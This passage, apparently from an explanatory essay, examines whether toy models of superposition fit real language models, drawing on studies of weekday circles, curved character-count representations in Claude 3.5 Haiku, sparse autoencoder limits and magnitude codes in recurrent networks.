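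A plane of activations might contain only two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as indicators for different dog breeds. A circle's two coordinates are not independent, because a point at the far right must be halfway up. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers scored how far each group was from being reducible. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Few other high-scoring groups had a clear meaning, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

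They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. At the word "Monday", they changed the model's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of that word's activations, so the circle carried most of the information about the day that the model needed. GPT-2 also has a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

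This experiment does not show that a model adds days by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. The model combines the two numbers in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22–25. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

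Llama represents the sum itself by positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other periods, and together give the value. Changing those positions changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, though the researchers had to exaggerate the change tenfold. So the model does compute with multidimensional features, but their periods come from base-10 arithmetic, not the calendar.

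### One circle or seven points?

The weekday circle may instead consist of seven ordinary features, each with its own direction, that correlations arranged in a ring. Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months in this way from word co-occurrence alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word embeddings form such circles when how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. Their predictions also match large language models. However, the geometry persists even without sentences that mention two months together. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics of many words, which for months would be the time of year. A circle can therefore come from word statistics and still reflect a real continuous quantity.

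If the model represents days on a continuous circle, positions between two days should be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was small. Clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

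The shift also had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday halfway towards its neighbour. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the weekday plane, along the direction that separates early from late, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

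When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. When sentences expressed uncertainty between two days, their activations moved from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, rather than into the gap between the days. These results favour seven separate states, but the uneven changes in output are less direct evidence because the model's scores for the weekday words partly account for them. Weekdays are also inherently discrete, and the researchers did not test a continuous concept such as colour.

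A researcher who treats the days of the week as separate features counts more superposition than one who treats them as values of a single two-dimensional feature. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a feature capacity of 2/7 each, and neighbouring days overlap by 0.62 (author's arithmetic). This overlap is interference if the days are separate features. If they are values of one feature, that feature shares the plane with no other, and the overlap reflects that Monday is close to Tuesday.

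### A number stored on a curve

Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, provides better evidence of a single variable that needs several dimensions. To continue text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and that six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe also explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, which on its own might suggest a single direction.

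Ten latents in a sparse dictionary divide up this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at a time. When the researchers removed the curve's subspace, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

If the model stored the count in one dimension, the largest of the 150 values would need a very long vector, or neighbouring values would be hard to separate. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve is a compromise between these options, and it also makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. The model makes this comparison in attention heads, the components that let one position in a text draw on others. One head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up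 with a slightly larger width, which raises their cosine similarity from at most about 0.25 to almost 1. This rotation would be impossible if the count were a single number, because a linear map could only rescale or shift it.

Squeezing many values into a few dimensions produces a pattern of overlaps that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Suppose the values lie around a circle and each angle θ has the five coordinates

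(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5.

The overlap between two values Δ degrees apart is then (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. It falls from 1 at the same angle to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches about −0.25 at 108 degrees, and rises again to 0.2 at 180 degrees (author's example). The positive overlap between opposite values serves no purpose. Gurnee and colleagues compare ringing to interference weights, so the toy models' basic trade-off still applies here. The main difference is that overlaps between neighbouring counts are useful, and minimising all overlaps would destroy the order of the counts.

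*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a sparse autoencoder to represent a curved feature. A small group of latents can span the whole subspace containing the curve, or many latents can each cover one stretch of the curve, as the ten character-count latents do. A researcher who examined those ten latents separately would see ten position detectors and could miss that they together represent one quantity.

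### Rare and independent features

The basic toy model makes every feature equally rare and independent of the others, but neither condition holds exactly in language. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and argues that they represent something real in the model. Some properties of text are common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches the frequently active latents for ones that identify a language. A latent for French, for example, would be active throughout a French document.

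Frequent features can still share dimensions in the toy model, but sharing reduces the loss by less. Pairing two features reduces the loss ninefold when each is active on 10% of inputs, but only by a factor of 1.75 when each is active on 40% (author's arithmetic). Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument about the character count, which is active on almost every token. They therefore consider its subspace less likely to hold other features in superposition, which makes their removal experiment easier to interpret.

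Other measurements agree with the toy models, in which features that are active together get perpendicular directions if there is room. Gupta and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction for clock time is at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside that plane. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. These are a few carefully chosen variables, so they don't establish how much a typical pair of features overlaps.

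### Linear coding

The toy model assumes that activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Features that form circles or curves fit a broader version of this assumption, because each lies in a linear subspace of a few dimensions, and activations can be a sum of vectors from many such subspaces. Engels and colleagues propose this revised superposition hypothesis, with nearly perpendicular subspaces in place of nearly perpendicular directions.

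Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a different kind of code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and repeat them in order. A linear code would keep the symbol at each position in a separate subspace, so replacing the contents of one subspace should change one symbol. This replacement worked every time in networks with 1,024 hidden units but failed in networks with 48 or 64, although these smaller networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

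The small networks encoded each symbol's position in the length of its vector. They let in less of each new symbol as the sequence went on, so the same symbol had a longer vector if it came earlier. Decimal digits work similarly. If someone stores 3 and then 7 as 3.7, they can read off the 3, subtract it, and multiply the remainder by ten to get the 7 (author's example). To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one symbol's vector and added another's, scaling both for the position they wanted to change. The edit succeeded 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64.

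"A in position 1" and "A in position 2" therefore have nearly parallel vectors of different lengths. No linear readout can separate them, and a sparse autoencoder that looks for distinct directions would probably merge them. The toy models' limits still hold for linear readouts, but not for a network that decodes its state one magnitude level at a time.

Such codes may be rare in large models. The experiment gives this some support, because networks with 512 or more units had a separate subspace for each position. Language models have thousands of dimensions, and a transformer keeps separate activations for every token, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. However, edits based on magnitude also worked about 95% of the time in the large recurrent networks, so finding a linear code does not rule out a magnitude code in the same network. The experiment does not measure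 how often transformers use magnitude codes.

### A definite list of features

The researcher chooses the number of features, n, in a toy model, but even the meaning of n is uncertain for a language model. Garg and colleagues treat a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, so features exist whether or not a model represents them, and there is no limit to how many one could define. Their theorems concern how many features a layer could store. The count for an actual layer depends on which functions a researcher tests and how accurately they must be readable. Curved features are also ambiguous to count. For example, the character count is one variable, but it takes up six dimensions, corresponds to ten latents and has 150 values, and any of these numbers could go into a total.

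The size of a dictionary does not settle the matter, because the researcher chooses that too. A wider dictionary may also spend its extra latents on features it has already found. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and giving it n latents leaves an error proportional to 1/n^β. A feature with a single direction gains nothing from a second latent, but a curve can keep improving as more latents cover it. The best number of latents for feature i is then proportional to

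1/i^γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the common features keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary widens. For α = 1 and β = 1/3, γ is 1.5, so the most common feature receives about 38% of all latents, and a dictionary 1,000 times as wide finds only about 100 times as many features (author's arithmetic). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. Whether latents concentrate on the common features therefore depends on how quickly additional latents improve the fit to real curved features.

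Perfect reconstruction does not identify the features either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along only one direction v. Take a perpendicular direction u and two latents with directions

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u.

When both latents are equally active, their components along u cancel and their sum points along v. At θ = 60 degrees, each latent has a cosine of only 0.5 with v, yet the two together reconstruct it exactly. Any other angle below 90 degrees also works, so infinitely many autoencoders have zero error. Removing one of the two latents at 60 degrees causes as much squared error as removing both, and at 80 degrees it causes more than eight times as much (author's arithmetic). A large effect from deleting a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent is a real feature. The construction needs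 at least two active latents, so a strict enough sparsity limit would rule it out, but a sparser dictionary can still be wrong, as with absorption.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders leave part of a language model's activations unexplained, and researchers call this residual "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that features a wider dictionary would find make up at most part of it. They studied the error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction, for autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

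In the first test, a linear map from the activation to the autoencoder's error explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. If an autoencoder finds one of two perpendicular features and misses the other, the error is the missing feature's contribution, and a linear map can recover it exactly by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction (author's example). Errors from latents that switch on or off at the wrong time would be harder to predict linearly.

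Nonlinear error, the part that the map could not predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries became wider, if the average number of active latents was unchanged. Wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well than those trained on the linear error reconstructed theirs, and their latents were harder to interpret. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. If nonlinear error stays roughly constant at even larger widths, widening the dictionary would never remove all the dark matter.

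Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put imperfect reconstructions into a model, the linear and nonlinear errors raised its prediction loss in proportion to their sizes. A better search for latent values reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Predictions based on autoencoders from earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so earlier layers explain some of what looks unexplained in a later one.

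### A single layer judged by reconstruction

The basic toy model has one hidden layer and is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model builds some features over several layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads in the first layer each write the character count along an almost straight line, but their sum is curved, and heads in the next layer sharpen it. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count, compared with 97% for eleven heads across both layers. A researcher who studied only one head would conclude that the count is one-dimensional and imprecise.

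The model also combines several attention heads to estimate how many characters are left on a line. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of other heads vary most over different ranges, so together they distinguish all the values that matter. Superposition within a single layer does not describe this well, because the feature is complete only after several components have contributed.

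The choice of layer also explains part of the disagreement about weekdays. Earlier work had found that moving an activation around the weekday circle changed a model's predictions smoothly, which suggested a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the smooth change when they intervened in layer 28, close to the output, but when they intervened in layer 2, the later layers turned equal movements into steps. Late in a network, an activation may mostly reflect the probabilities of the next token, so a smooth response there is weak evidence about the concept that earlier layers used.

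Reconstruction is also a flawed standard because a network needs a feature only as far as later computation uses it. Toy models account for this with importance weights Iᵢ, but the researcher sets them in advance and they are the same for every input. In a language model, importance depends on context. For example, the character count matters a great deal just before a possible line break and hardly at all elsewhere. A perfect reconstruction would also include the small shift of "late on Monday" towards Tuesday in the activations, but the model seems not to use this shift when predicting the hour. Similarly, a network may not use features that its layers merely make readable.

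Reconstruction error is still a reasonable first guide to how much an error harms predictions. Engels and colleagues found that errors harmed predictions roughly in proportion to their size, which suggests that, on average, large parts of the activations are also important. We can infer little about any particular feature from this average.

| Toy-model assumption | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails | Conclusion affected |
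|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature has one direction | The weekday circle behaves like seven separate states | The character count lies on a curve in six dimensions | Overlap may carry meaning, so it cannot all count as interference |
| Features are rare and independent | Few latents are active on any one token | Some latents are active on over 10% of tokens, and months co-occur in a regular pattern | Sharing thresholds and regular shapes may not carry over |
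| Features add up linearly | Circles and curves lie in linear subspaces, and large recurrent networks have linear codes | Small recurrent networks store position by magnitude | Methods that look for directions can miss information |
| The list of features is known | Researchers can name and test individual variables | Dictionary size is a choice, and different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well | Features per dimension has no agreed value in a real layer |
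| One layer's reconstruction is the goal | Reconstruction errors harm predictions in proportion to their size | Several layers build one feature, and models ignore some readable information | Low reconstruction error does not show which features a model uses |
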